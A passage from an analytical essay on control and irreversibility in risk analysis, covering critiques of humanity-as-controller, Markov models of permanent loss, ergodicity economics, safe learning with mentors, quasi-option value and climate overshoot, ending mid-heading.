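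The claim that nobody ever had control is too strong. In another essay, *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee argues only that humans have much less control over technology than they think, and Lee (2024), in *Are We In Control?*, asks how much they have. People with a little control can still lose it. Watson and Brezovec recommend observing how a system works and shaping its conditions instead of giving orders. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they call control. For example, a delivery company can usually get parcels delivered by setting routes and paying bonuses, without steering its drivers' trucks.

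After scientists found that industrial chemicals called CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and once the bans took effect the layer began to recover. Chin and colleagues present this as a control loop at the scale of humanity. More precisely, governments ran the loop, using officials and laws to enforce the bans. The case is good evidence that states can sometimes control a global outcome together, but weaker evidence that "humanity" can do so whenever it needs to.

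Partial control of this kind can shrink. A government that closes its monitoring stations will notice the next problem later, and one that dismisses its inspectors will find a ban harder to enforce. The loss can also be gradual, and nobody else has to gain the control that people lose. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), whom Chin and colleagues cite, describe people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over more of the work. According to *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, the political theorist Langdon Winner saw a similar pattern in older technologies, which people adopt to improve their lives, come to depend on, and end up with little say over.

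Even so, the sceptics are right that partial control by several actors does not necessarily amount to control of the whole. Suppose ten countries fish the same sea, and each controls its own fleet. Each wants a large catch, and together they destroy the stock. Every government achieves its goal for the year, but none controls the number of fish. An analyst who has shown that each state can control its own actions still has to show that the states would act together.

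Treating humanity as an actor can also make the analysis circular. Chin and colleagues allow an observer to infer a group's goals from its behaviour, which is reasonable for a field such as mathematics, where people visibly work towards new theorems. But if an analyst infers humanity's goals from whatever happens, humanity will always seem to be achieving them. It is safer to name particular actors and ask what each has said it wants.

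### When control is harmful

Nyholm argues that the value of control depends on who is controlling whom or what, whereas work on AI safety often treats control as good because it prevents accidents. Self-control may be good in itself, and Kant considered it part of a person's inner worth. Organisations can have something like self-control too, as when a military unit keeps its own weapons in check. But controlling another adult can be wrong even if it makes everyone safer, as slavery would be even under a kind owner.

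Nyholm extends the argument to robots that resemble people. Losing control of them might be dangerous, but complete control over them would at least symbolise one person controlling another. More control can also reduce safety. In an example Nyholm takes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a self-driving car obeys a passenger's order to stop in the middle of a highway and causes a crash.

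People accept a good deal of control over others, as when teachers run classrooms and employers direct their staff. Nyholm also accepts that control over one's children can be good. The argument is therefore strongest against complete control over adults and weaker against limited powers with a clear purpose.

It still matters for risk analysis, because many safety measures work by giving some people power over others. An analyst who counts only the reduction in risk leaves out a disadvantage of these measures. In the extreme case, the control is itself the catastrophe, as in the unremovable dictatorship Greaves describes. That dictatorship would satisfy all four of Chin and colleagues' requirements for control very well, since their definition does not require the goals to be good.

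### "Governments would contain the outbreak"

A risk report might use this sentence to argue that a new disease is unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. "Governments" could mean one health ministry, a provincial authority or nearly 200 states acting together. "Contain" could mean ending every chain of infection, keeping the disease within one country, or keeping the number of patients below what hospitals can treat. The sentence also omits much of what the four requirements cover.

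| Requirement | What a reader would need to know | One way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | Who chooses the goal, and when they would replace it | Ministers keep trying to trace every case long after the disease has spread too widely |
| A working control loop | Who would detect the disease, who would act, and how quickly | People without symptoms spread it and never take a test |
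| Requisite variety | How many cases, and what kinds of disease, the health service can handle | Hospitals that prepared for influenza face a disease that spreads through water |
| Aligned subsystems | Whether provinces, businesses and the public would cooperate | A province hides its first cases to protect its tourist trade |

The sentence also leaves out the state the government would start from. Suppose officials can trace the contacts of up to 500 cases, and cases double every three days. A laboratory receives its first samples when there are 50 cases. If the results and the decision take six days, there are 200 cases when tracing begins, which is within the officials' capacity. If they take 12 days, there are 800 cases, and tracing alone will fail even though the staff are just as good. The same inputs could control the outbreak from the earlier state but not from the later one.

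Control needs all four requirements, so the chance of containment may be lower than it looks. If each requirement has an independent 90% chance of being met, the chance that all four are met is 66%. At 80% each, it is 41%. The requirements are probably not independent, because a country with good laboratories is also more likely to have good hospitals, and this would raise the combined chance. But the combined chance can't be higher than the chance of meeting the least likely requirement.

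A more useful sentence would be: "If provinces report cases within two days and the health ministry begins tracing before there are 500 cases, the ministry has about a 70% chance of ending transmission in the country within three months." The figures are invented, but an epidemiologist could check each against past outbreaks.

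## How does the arithmetic of risk change when some mistakes are permanent?

An analyst's judgements about which losses are recoverable, and who could bring about the recovery, usually enter the calculation as transitions between a model's states. Leaving out a single low-probability transition can change a thousand-year risk estimate from more than half to zero.

### Setbacks that may become permanent

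Suppose the world is always in one of three states: intact, in a setback, or lost. Each year an intact world has a 1% chance of falling into a setback, and a world in a setback has a 5% chance of recovering. If no setback can become permanent, the world alternates between the first two states forever. In the long run it spends five-sixths of its time intact and one-sixth in setbacks, which last 20 years on average. The chance of permanent loss is zero over any horizon because the model has no transition into the lost state.

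Now suppose that each year of setback also has a 0.5% chance of becoming permanent. "Lost" is then an absorbing state. If Iₙ, Sₙ and Lₙ are the probabilities of the three states after *n* years, then:

Iₙ₊₁ = 0.99 Iₙ + 0.05 Sₙ

Sₙ₊₁ = 0.01 Iₙ + 0.945 Sₙ

Lₙ₊₁ = Lₙ + 0.005 Sₙ

A world in a setback has a 5% chance of recovering each year and a 0.5% chance of permanent loss, so its chance of staying in the setback is 0.945. A world that starts intact has a 99% chance of being intact after one year and a 1% chance of being in a setback. In the second year, the chance of being intact is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or 98.06%. The chance of a setback is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.945 × 0.01, or about 1.94%, and the chance of loss is 0.005 × 0.01, or 0.005%. Repeating these steps gives the rest of the table.

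| Years | Intact | Setback | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 98.06% | 1.94% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 7% | 54% |

A rough calculation confirms the last row. A setback ends in recovery ten times as often as in permanent loss, so one setback in 11 is permanent. An intact period lasts 100 years on average and a setback now lasts about 18, so a new setback begins roughly every 118 years. The world therefore lasts about 1,300 years on average before permanent loss. That is a hazard rate of just under 0.08% a year, or about a 54% chance of loss over a thousand years.

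A 0.5% annual chance of permanent loss would be hard to detect from historical records. Suppose historians have good records of 200 years of setbacks, none of which became permanent. If the true chance is 0.5% a year, they would still see no permanent losses 37% of the time, so the record is only weak evidence that the chance is zero. If a permanent loss would leave no historians, any who are around to check will find no such loss in their records, whatever the chance is.

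The extra transition also changes the value of a safety measure. If no setback can become permanent, doubling the yearly chance of recovery to 10% only shortens bad periods, reducing the time spent in setbacks from 17% to 9%. If setbacks can become permanent, the same measure also cuts the chance of loss over a thousand years from 54% to 35%, about as much as halving the number of setbacks would. An analyst who leaves out permanence would badly undervalue food stockpiles and anything else that speeds up recovery.

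Like a constant hazard rate, the model's fixed rates are also an assumption about human control.

### One world and the average of many

Of 100 parallel worlds with these rates, about 54 would be lost within a thousand years. But people live in only one world, and an average over many worlds can be a poor guide to what happens in any one of them.

Peters and Adamou (2018) illustrate this with a repeated gamble in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*. Each round, a player tosses a fair coin, gaining 50% of their current wealth on heads and losing 40% on tails. On average, one round multiplies wealth by (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5%.

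After two rounds, a player who started with $100 has $225, $90, $90 or $36, all equally likely. The average is $110.25, but three of the four outcomes are below $100. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Heads and tails come up about equally often in the long run, so a typical player's wealth falls by 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round.

| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
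|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110 | $90 | 25% |
| 20 | $265 | $35 | 25% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |

The average rises because a few players become enormously rich. After 100 rounds, more than half of the average comes from the about one player in 62,000 who threw at least 71 heads. If a vast number of players pooled their winnings, each would receive roughly the average, but a single player or a single civilisation has nobody to pool with.

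A process is ergodic if the average over many copies equals the average of one copy over a long time. The player's wealth is not ergodic, because the average over many players grows while one player's average over a long time shrinks.

A player can avoid long-run losses on the typical path by betting less. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the game in which the player stakes a fraction α of their wealth each round. Average wealth grows by 5% × α a round, so staking everything gives the highest average. On the typical path, wealth is multiplied by √((1 + 0.5α)(1 − 0.4α)) a round. This factor is highest when the player stakes a quarter of their wealth, which gives growth of about 0.6% a round.

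Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using rewards. Baumann and colleagues report that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the game still learned to bet in a way that shrank its wealth.

Nothing in the coin game is permanent, because a lucky run can restore any fortune. Another of their examples does include an absorbing state, one that can't be left. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route takes 10 but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe route 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes an average of only 99 deliveries, earning 8,910 points, before it is destroyed. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

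The mistake is to value each trip separately, as if the robot would always be there for the next one. Averaging over many robots does not cause this mistake. If one adds up each robot's points over a whole run and then averages the totals, the safe route has the higher average for every run of 23 trips or more. An analyst can make the same mistake by judging a dangerous policy one year at a time.

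### Does expected utility theory already cover this?

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, assigns each outcome a utility, which measures how much the person values it. It recommends the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, holds that expected utility is usually the wrong thing to maximise. Peters and Adamou argue that nobody experiences an expected utility, since only one of the possible outcomes will happen. They propose that people maximise the long-term growth rate of their wealth.

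They also show that maximising growth is the same as maximising expected utility if the utility function matches how wealth changes. The matching utility is proportional to wealth when gains and losses are fixed amounts, and is the logarithm of wealth when they multiply wealth, as in the coin game. A player with logarithmic utility refuses to stake everything in that game, because the expected change in utility, ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, is about −0.05. A player whose utility is proportional to wealth accepts every time, and almost certainly ends up with next to nothing.

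Critics reply that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) point out in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that the theory applies to a single choice by a single person, where there is nothing to average over time. The theory uses expected utility only to rank the options and doesn't require that anyone actually receive it.

They also offer a counterexample to maximising growth. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that run for three rounds. Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves them with less than a cent. Each round, process B multiplies their wealth by 10 with probability 99.99%, and otherwise by 10 to the power of −200,000. B gives a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million, and almost everyone would choose it. But the average base-10 logarithm of growth per round is −3 for A and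 about −19 for B, so maximising growth means choosing A.

The example works because three rounds are far short of the long run, and because exactly how little money is left makes no practical difference to a ruined person. A growth rate is therefore of little use for analyzing risk over a short horizon, and it can make one ruinous loss look far worse than another when no one would notice the difference.

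Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares maximising growth with maximising expected utility on a standard investment problem. An investor divides money between a safe asset with return *r* and a risky one with expected return μ and volatility σ. The share in the risky asset that maximises growth is (μ − r)/σ². The share that maximises expected utility, with a common type of utility function, is (μ − r)/(γσ²), where γ measures the investor's aversion to risk. If the risky asset has an expected return of 6% and volatility of 20%, and the safe one returns 2%, an investor maximising growth puts everything in the risky asset. An investor maximising expected utility does the same if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), but puts only a quarter there if γ is 4.

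Toda objects that ergodicity economics has produced few testable predictions beyond this, and has no answer to ordinary problems such as how much to save for retirement. Peters and Adamou say that it does predict something testable, namely that people's apparent attitude to risk should change when the way their wealth grows changes. In an experiment by Meder and colleagues, participants were more cautious when gambles multiplied their money than when gambles added to or subtracted from it. Doctor and colleagues answer that multiplicative gambles are harder to work out, and that this difficulty could itself make people more cautious. They add that the experiment's analysis treated each of 312 rounds as a separate choice, although participants received only a final payout.

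In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification. They consider growth maximisation always incompatible with expected utility theory, which is a stronger claim than Toda's. Eleven authors replied that Ford and Kay had made two mistakes. Ford and Kay answered in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* that their criticism had still not been addressed.

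As the critics say, expected utility theory can handle permanent losses, provided the analyst assigns utilities to whole histories, including those in which the world is lost. But Peters and Adamou are right that a gamble with a favourable average can still make ruin nearly certain. This is a practical problem for analysts who value the future in proportion to the number of lives in it. If each round of the coin game multiplied the number of future lives, their linear utility would require them to stake every life each time. Some people will reject linear value for this reason, others will accept the gamble, and the mathematics of ergodicity cannot settle who is right.

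### Regret, and the assumption that errors wash out

In these examples the chances are known in advance. Permanent mistakes are a more serious problem for a learner, which has to act before it knows which actions are dangerous. Researchers usually measure a learner's performance by its regret, which is the total reward a reference policy, often the best possible one, would have earned minus what the learner earned.

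A typical guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so the average regret per step approaches zero. For example, if regret is √T, the learner loses 100 points over 10,000 steps, or 0.01 points per step. Over a million steps it loses 1,000 points, or 0.001 points per step. Such a learner can try everything and still do well on average, because its early mistakes matter less and less. But if one mistake loses a point on every later step, regret grows in proportion to T and the average doesn't approach zero.

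In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error. They show why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

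Suppose Heaven gives one point a step and Hell gives none. If the agent picks its action by a fixed rule, swapping the two destinations makes that rule fail, and the agent loses T − 1 points. If it tosses a coin, it loses about half of that on average. Caution does not help either, because the agent can learn what an action does only by taking it, and it gets only one try. No algorithm can guarantee good results here without a further assumption.

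Researchers usually assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes. Some ensure this by periodically resetting the agent to its starting point. With a reset every 100 steps, an agent that lands in Hell loses at most 100 points and can choose the other action next time. Resets are realistic for a video game or a simulator, but they would be a large assumption about a power grid, let alone a civilisation.

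Others assume that the agent can get from any state to any other if it takes the right actions, so Hell has an exit. If the way back to Heaven takes 50 steps, one wrong choice loses the agent about 50 points however long it runs, which is negligible over a million steps. The three-state model without permanent loss relies on the same assumption.

A less obvious approach leaves the permanent error in the problem but stops counting it. Researchers compare the agent with the best policy from the position the agent has reached, without asking whether a better policy would have avoided that position. In Hell every action is equally bad, so an agent there has almost no further regret and, as Plaut and colleagues note, counts as successful. By the same standard, a government that had caused a permanent collapse would get a perfect score if it managed the aftermath well.

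Some researchers allow for permanent errors but give the agent enough knowledge to avoid them, such as a list of dangerous actions or a policy that is already safe. Instead of assuming that the agent can recover, they assume that somebody knew the dangers beforehand.

### Asking someone who knows

An agent that cannot safely try an action might ask about it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor to show what they would do in its current situation. The agent's score for each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe then, and its overall score is the product of these chances. Small risks accumulate over many steps, just as small annual risks do over centuries, so a low average risk per step is not enough. The total extra chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, has to approach zero as the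 number of steps grows.

The agent should also need less help over time, so that the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks this rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never causes one.

The proof divides the situations into many sections. In each section one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks which action is safe only 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about half of them wrong. A wrong action might carry an average risk of only one in 40,000, but the agent would take about 450,000 of them, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe would be less than one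 in 10,000.

A guarantee is possible under two main conditions. The mentor's policy must come from a known family that is simple enough to learn, in the technical sense that there is a limit on how many arbitrary patterns the family can fit. For some families, the situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places.

The other condition is "local generalization", which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action *a* in situation *x*, and m(x) is the mentor's action there, then for any other situation *x′*:

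|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The right-hand side is the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant L. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as safe for a similar spot of 3.1 mm.

The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's actions. It takes the predicted action if the mentor took that action when asked in a sufficiently similar earlier situation, and otherwise it asks the mentor. The simplicity of the family limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and local generalization limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Together they drive both the total extra risk and the rate of asking towards zero.

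The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards in a world with irreversible moves and no resets. The 2025 paper proves that it can, under similar conditions, even if the number of possible states is infinite. It measures regret by starting the mentor and the agent from the same point and letting each choose its own actions, so an agent in Hell is compared with a mentor in Heaven. Plaut and colleagues split this regret into the loss from reaching worse states and the loss from choosing worse actions once there. Judging the agent only from its own later position would leave out the first loss.

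The guarantee is weak in complicated environments. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, over a million steps each comes to about 3% of T if *n* is 1, but 53% if *n* is 10. If *n* is 10, it would take about 10²² steps to reduce that share to 10%.

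Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs heavy computation, a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and an agent that can observe its situation completely. Reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem.

The result drops the assumption that errors are recoverable, but adds one about control, namely that a competent mentor is available whenever the agent asks and answers before the agent acts. This is reasonable when a surgeon supervises a surgical robot, but in an unprecedented catastrophe there may be nobody who knows which actions are safe. The guarantee also limits regret only relative to the mentor, so an agent that follows its mentor into Hell has zero regret.

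Plaut and colleagues want to study cautious learning without a mentor. An agent might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as people become more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their model does not include this, and neither does the three-state model, where the tenth setback is just as likely to become permanent as the first. If survivors learned from each setback, the chance of permanent loss would fall over time, but only in worlds that had survived the earlier setbacks.

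## Does irreversibility argue for waiting or for acting early?

When nobody knows which action is safe, waiting to learn more may be better than guessing. Economists have studied this choice since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry published a similar result. Both results concern choices like the one about the redwood forest, where development can't be undone and better information will arrive later. In such cases, an analysis that ignores the coming information undervalues preservation, a bias economists call the irreversibility effect.

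### Waiting to learn what land is worth

Suppose an authority must decide whether to develop or preserve a tract of wild land. Developing it now yields $2 million today and $5 million later. Preserving it yields nothing today, but there is a 40% chance that the preserved land will turn out to be worth $12 million later, perhaps because a plant that grows there contains a valuable drug. Otherwise, the preserved land will be worth nothing. If the authority preserves the land now, it can still change its mind and develop it later, which would yield $5 million.

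An analyst who expects to learn nothing compares averages. Keeping the land wild permanently is worth 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 on average, slightly less than the 5 from developing it later. Preserving it today is therefore worth at most 5, while developing it today is worth 7, so the analyst recommends developing now.

Now suppose researchers will discover the land's true value before the later decision. The authority will keep the land wild if it is worth 12 and develop it if not, so preserving today is worth 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.8, which beats 7. The quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of preserving, 7.8 − 5 = 2.8. If P is the later value of the land when preserved and D its later value when developed, then:

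QOV = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

E stands for expected value. In the first term the authority chooses after learning the truth, and in the second it chooses before. The difference can't be negative, because an authority that knows the truth can still make the choice it would have made without knowing it. The result doesn't require the authority to dislike risk.

An analyst who compares averages can correct the mistake by subtracting 2.8 from the value of developing now, which reduces it from 7 to 4.2, less than 5. But if developing yielded 3 today instead of 2, it would be worth 8 in total, or 5.2 after the subtraction, and the authority should go ahead even though it can't undo the development and would learn more by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher never denied this. Irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, but the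 analyst still has to weigh those benefits against the costs.

With the original figures, the prospect of learning more changes the decision only if the chance that the land is worth 12 is between 29% and 58%. The authority should develop now if the chance is lower, even if it will later learn the land's value, and preserve the land if the chance is higher, even if it will never learn more.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, use a partly hypothetical case about a remote mountain area in Mexico where a deliberate search had found a wild perennial relative of corn. They put the expected future benefits at $3.111 billion for developing the area and $0.763 billion for preserving it. Even with this large gap, the quasi-option value was $0.328 billion. Development is therefore justified only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

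There are few estimates from real decisions. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. A survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa found a much larger effect. To give up a year in which they could learn more, people implicitly wanted compensation of over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. In that case, the value of waiting counted against cleaning up the lake now.

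### What the 7.8 takes for granted

The advice to wait assumes that the research will give the right answer in time, and that the authority will still control the land when it does. Small changes to these assumptions reverse the result.

| If the authority waits | Value of waiting | Value of developing now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns nothing | 5.0 | 7 | Develop |
| It learns the truth | 7.8 | 7 | Wait |
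| It gets a study that is right 90% of the time | 7.2 | 7 | Wait |
| It gets a study that is right 80% of the time | 6.6 | 7 | Develop |
| It learns the truth, but there is a 40% chance that somebody develops the land anyway | 6.7 | 7 | Develop |

Waiting is worthwhile only if the study is right at least 86% of the time, and even a perfect study is not worth waiting for if it costs more than 0.8. The last row is an assumption about control. If a later government might sell the land whatever the researchers find, the present government may be preserving an option that nobody will use.

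### Two numbers with similar names

Investors have a similar idea. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price, and using the option gives up the chance to wait and see. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this to firms deciding whether to build a factory. Their option value is the gain from being able to choose now or later, rather than now or never. For the land, it is 7.8 − 7 = 0.8.

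In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) argued that the two concepts are formally equivalent, since postponing is valuable only because the decision-maker will learn something, and the information is valuable only because the decision-maker can postpone. Mensink and Requate found flaws in the proof in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) explain in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* that the two values coincide if an analyst who expected no new information would also wait, provided both calculations use the same baseline. The values differ if that analyst would go ahead, as in the land example.

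Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, describes quasi-option value as the value of learning if one waits, and Dixit and Pindyck's option value as the net value of waiting. Without learning, the authority would get 5 from waiting instead of 7, a loss of 2. Learning adds 2.8, which is the quasi-option value, and the net gain of 0.8 is Dixit and Pindyck's option value.

Both numbers support waiting if the analyst uses them correctly, but they are easy to confuse. The OECD chapter defines quasi-option value as the gain over the best immediate commitment. In this example, that gain is 0.8. An analyst who used 0.8 as the tax on development would compare 6.2 with 5 and wrongly develop. Another mistake is to add 2.8 to 7.8, which already includes it. An analyst who has drawn the whole decision tree, including the later choice and the information that will inform it, doesn't need to calculate a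 quasi-option value.

### When only acting brings information

In Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. Under dependent learning, information comes only from development. For example, an oil company may be unable to tell whether a structure off the California coast holds commercial quantities of oil until it drills exploratory wells. If waiting yields no information, the argument for waiting disappears, and the case for at least some development grows stronger.

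The choice then depends on how much land the authority must develop to learn its value. Suppose it must develop a tenth, and that value is proportional to area. The tenth yields 0.7 and the rest is worth 0.9 × 7.8, for a total of 7.72. This is better than developing everything (7) or waiting without learning anything (5). If the authority had to develop all the land to learn its value, the information would come too late to use.

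Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is often the more relevant case for the environment. The main uncertainty is usually about what preservation is worth, and biologists can, for example, study the medicinal properties of plants without clearing the forest. A pilot project is safe only if it leaves the rest of the system intact. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one wrong action is permanent, so even a small trial is unsafe.

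### When doing nothing is irreversible

The land example treats doing nothing as the reversible choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider lakes polluted by nutrients, where inaction does the lasting damage. The nutrients feed algae, and trout decline. If the authorities stop the pollution too late, another fish species may have taken the trout's place, and the trout may never return. If they clean up early and then learn the lake was in no danger, they can let the pollution resume. The value of keeping options open therefore favours early action.

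Under Fisher and Hanemann's more general rule, the correction for future learning is the value of information after acting now minus its value after not acting. For the land, information is worth 2.8 after preserving and nothing after developing. For the lake, it may be worth more after cleaning up than after waiting. The correction favours whichever choice, acting or not acting, leaves people better able to use what they learn. They also treat irreversible damage as an extreme case of slow recovery, in which the delay is infinite or at least outlasts the planning period. The planning period an analyst chooses can therefore affect how strongly the rule favours acting early.

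A treatment plant, however, is a sunk cost. The economist Charles Kolstad emphasised in 1996 that decisions about long-lived pollution often involve irreversible losses whether we act early or wait.

In a hypothetical case, cutting emissions costs 6, which nobody can recover. There is a 30% chance that continued emissions will do damage worth 40, and otherwise they are harmless. Cutting now prevents all the damage. Waiting to learn whether the emissions are harmful saves the 6 if they are harmless, but if they are not, we still have to pay for the cut, and part of the damage has become unavoidable. If that part is a quarter, waiting costs an average of 0.3 × (6 + 10) = 4.8, so it is better to wait. If it is 60%, waiting costs an average of 0.3 × (6 + 24) = 9, so it is better to cut now. The damage and the investment are irreversible in both versions, so irreversibility alone does not determine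 whether to wait.

Formal models disagree for similar reasons. Saphores and Carr summarize earlier work in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*. Pindyck found that more uncertainty about the social cost of pollution was a reason to delay investment. But Kolstad, like Alistair and David Ulph, found that the irreversibility effect depends on technical assumptions about the decision-maker's preferences and about how learning resolves the uncertainty. Saphores and Carr add that the Ulphs left out the sunk investment.

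Saphores and Carr model uncertainty about the amount of pollution. The stock of a pollutant decays at a steady rate but also fluctuates at random, and a planner can make one investment to cut emissions, whose cost can't be recovered. The planner observes the stock whether or not the investment goes ahead, so learning is independent of the decision. The planner should invest once the stock reaches a critical level. When the fluctuations are small, a slight increase in their size can raise or lower that level, depending on the costs, the decay rate and the discount rate. When they are large enough, the critical level falls to zero and the planner should invest at once.

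The reason is that damage in the model grows faster than the stock. If damage is the square of the stock, a steady stock of 10 does 100 units of damage. A stock that is equally likely to be 5 or 15 has the same average, but its expected damage is (25 + 225)/2 = 125 units. Fluctuations therefore raise the expected damage while the cost of the investment stays the same. The result would be weaker for a pollutant whose damage levels off. The model also ignores technological change, which can make it cheaper to act later.

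### When information triggers the collapse

In the cases considered so far, more information never does harm, because a decision-maker can ignore it. Kirk (2026) argues in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* that more precise information can raise the chance of a permanent collapse. The argument applies when people's beliefs drive their actions and those actions can destroy the system, as in a bank run.

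Suppose depositors think a bank is 80% likely to be sound. If that figure falls below 50%, they will withdraw their money and the bank will close for good. Without further news, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Now suppose a regulator will publish the result of a test that is right 90% of the time. There is a 26% chance of a bad result, which would lead depositors to think the bank only 31% likely to be sound and withdraw. The test therefore raises the chance of collapse from zero to 26%, and in nearly a third of those collapses the bank would have been sound. A test that is right only 60% of the time would be harmless, because even after a bad result depositors would still think the bank 73% likely to be sound.

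This reversal occurs when failure is permanent, people switch abruptly to a destructive action once their belief crosses a threshold, and their initial belief is on the safe side of that threshold. Kirk states the result for any belief near the threshold, but it holds only if the initial belief is on the safe side. If depositors began by thinking the bank 40% likely to be sound, they would withdraw without a test, and the 90% test would give the bank a 42% chance of surviving.

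Kirk also concludes that full transparency gives the lowest chance of survival, which is too strong. A perfect test would close the bank 20% of the time, less often than the 90% test. The bank example does support the more modest claim in *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) that greater precision can reduce the chance of continuing.

Kirk attributes the reversal to irreversible failure, but irreversibility alone does not explain it. A single decision-maker who wanted only to keep the bank open could read the test result and do nothing. The result is dangerous because depositors each have reason to act on it. Secrecy is therefore only one remedy, and insuring deposits or limiting withdrawals could make the result less dangerous without hiding it.

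It also matters whose survival the analyst counts. In another of Kirk's examples, a colonial power decides how much to learn about a colony's stability. The permanent failure is a revolt that ends colonial rule, which the people of the colony might not call a failure.

### What precaution requires

Precautionary rules often invoke irreversibility. The UN's 1992 Rio Declaration states that if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The OECD chapter presents quasi-option value as a more formal version of precaution. Under both, incomplete evidence does not justify carrying on as before, but with quasi-option value, the reason to hold back depends on what people can still learn.

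The irreversibility argument supports some precautionary rules better than others. A rule that delays clearing a forest until biologists have surveyed it fits the Arrow and Fisher model closely. A rule that bans a technology until somebody proves it safe fits badly if the evidence can come only from using it, and a small trial may then be the cautious choice. A rule against every irreversible act is impossible to follow when delay also has irreversible effects.

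Quasi-option value is also only one reason for precaution. It does not account for the loss of things that have no substitute, which is Sunstein's other conception of irreversibility, or for a wish to avoid large risks for their own sake. Calculating it also normally requires probabilities. For global warming, the OECD notes, analysts have very little idea of some of these, though waiting might reveal them. A general policy of keeping options open, as David Collingridge recommended for new technologies, may still make sense when nobody can calculate what an option is worth.

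An analyst who cites irreversibility as a reason to wait or to act should first say what each choice, including doing nothing, would make irreversible. They should then say what people expect to learn, by when and how reliably, and whether they would learn it without acting. For the lake, a useful claim might be: "If we delay the treatment plant for five years, a survey will probably tell us whether the trout are in danger, but there is a 20% chance that they will be past saving by then." An opponent could then dispute the 20%, for example, or whether anyone has funded the survey.

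## Can global warming be reversed after a temperature limit is passed?

Delay does less harm if people can repair the damage afterwards. Climate policy now depends on that possibility. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, almost all countries set a goal of keeping warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) called a breach of that limit "imminent and unavoidable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNEP says the task now is to keep the breach small and find a credible way back to 1.5°C by the end of the century.

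Overshoot means passing a temperature limit for a time with the intention of returning below it. An overshoot pathway is a projected course of emissions that would produce this rise and fall in temperature. Anyone who relies on such a pathway assumes that people will remove enough carbon dioxide from the air to bring the temperature down, which is an assumption about control. They usually also assume that the harms will shrink as the temperature falls, which is an assumption about reversibility.

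### How far above 1.5°C, and for how long?

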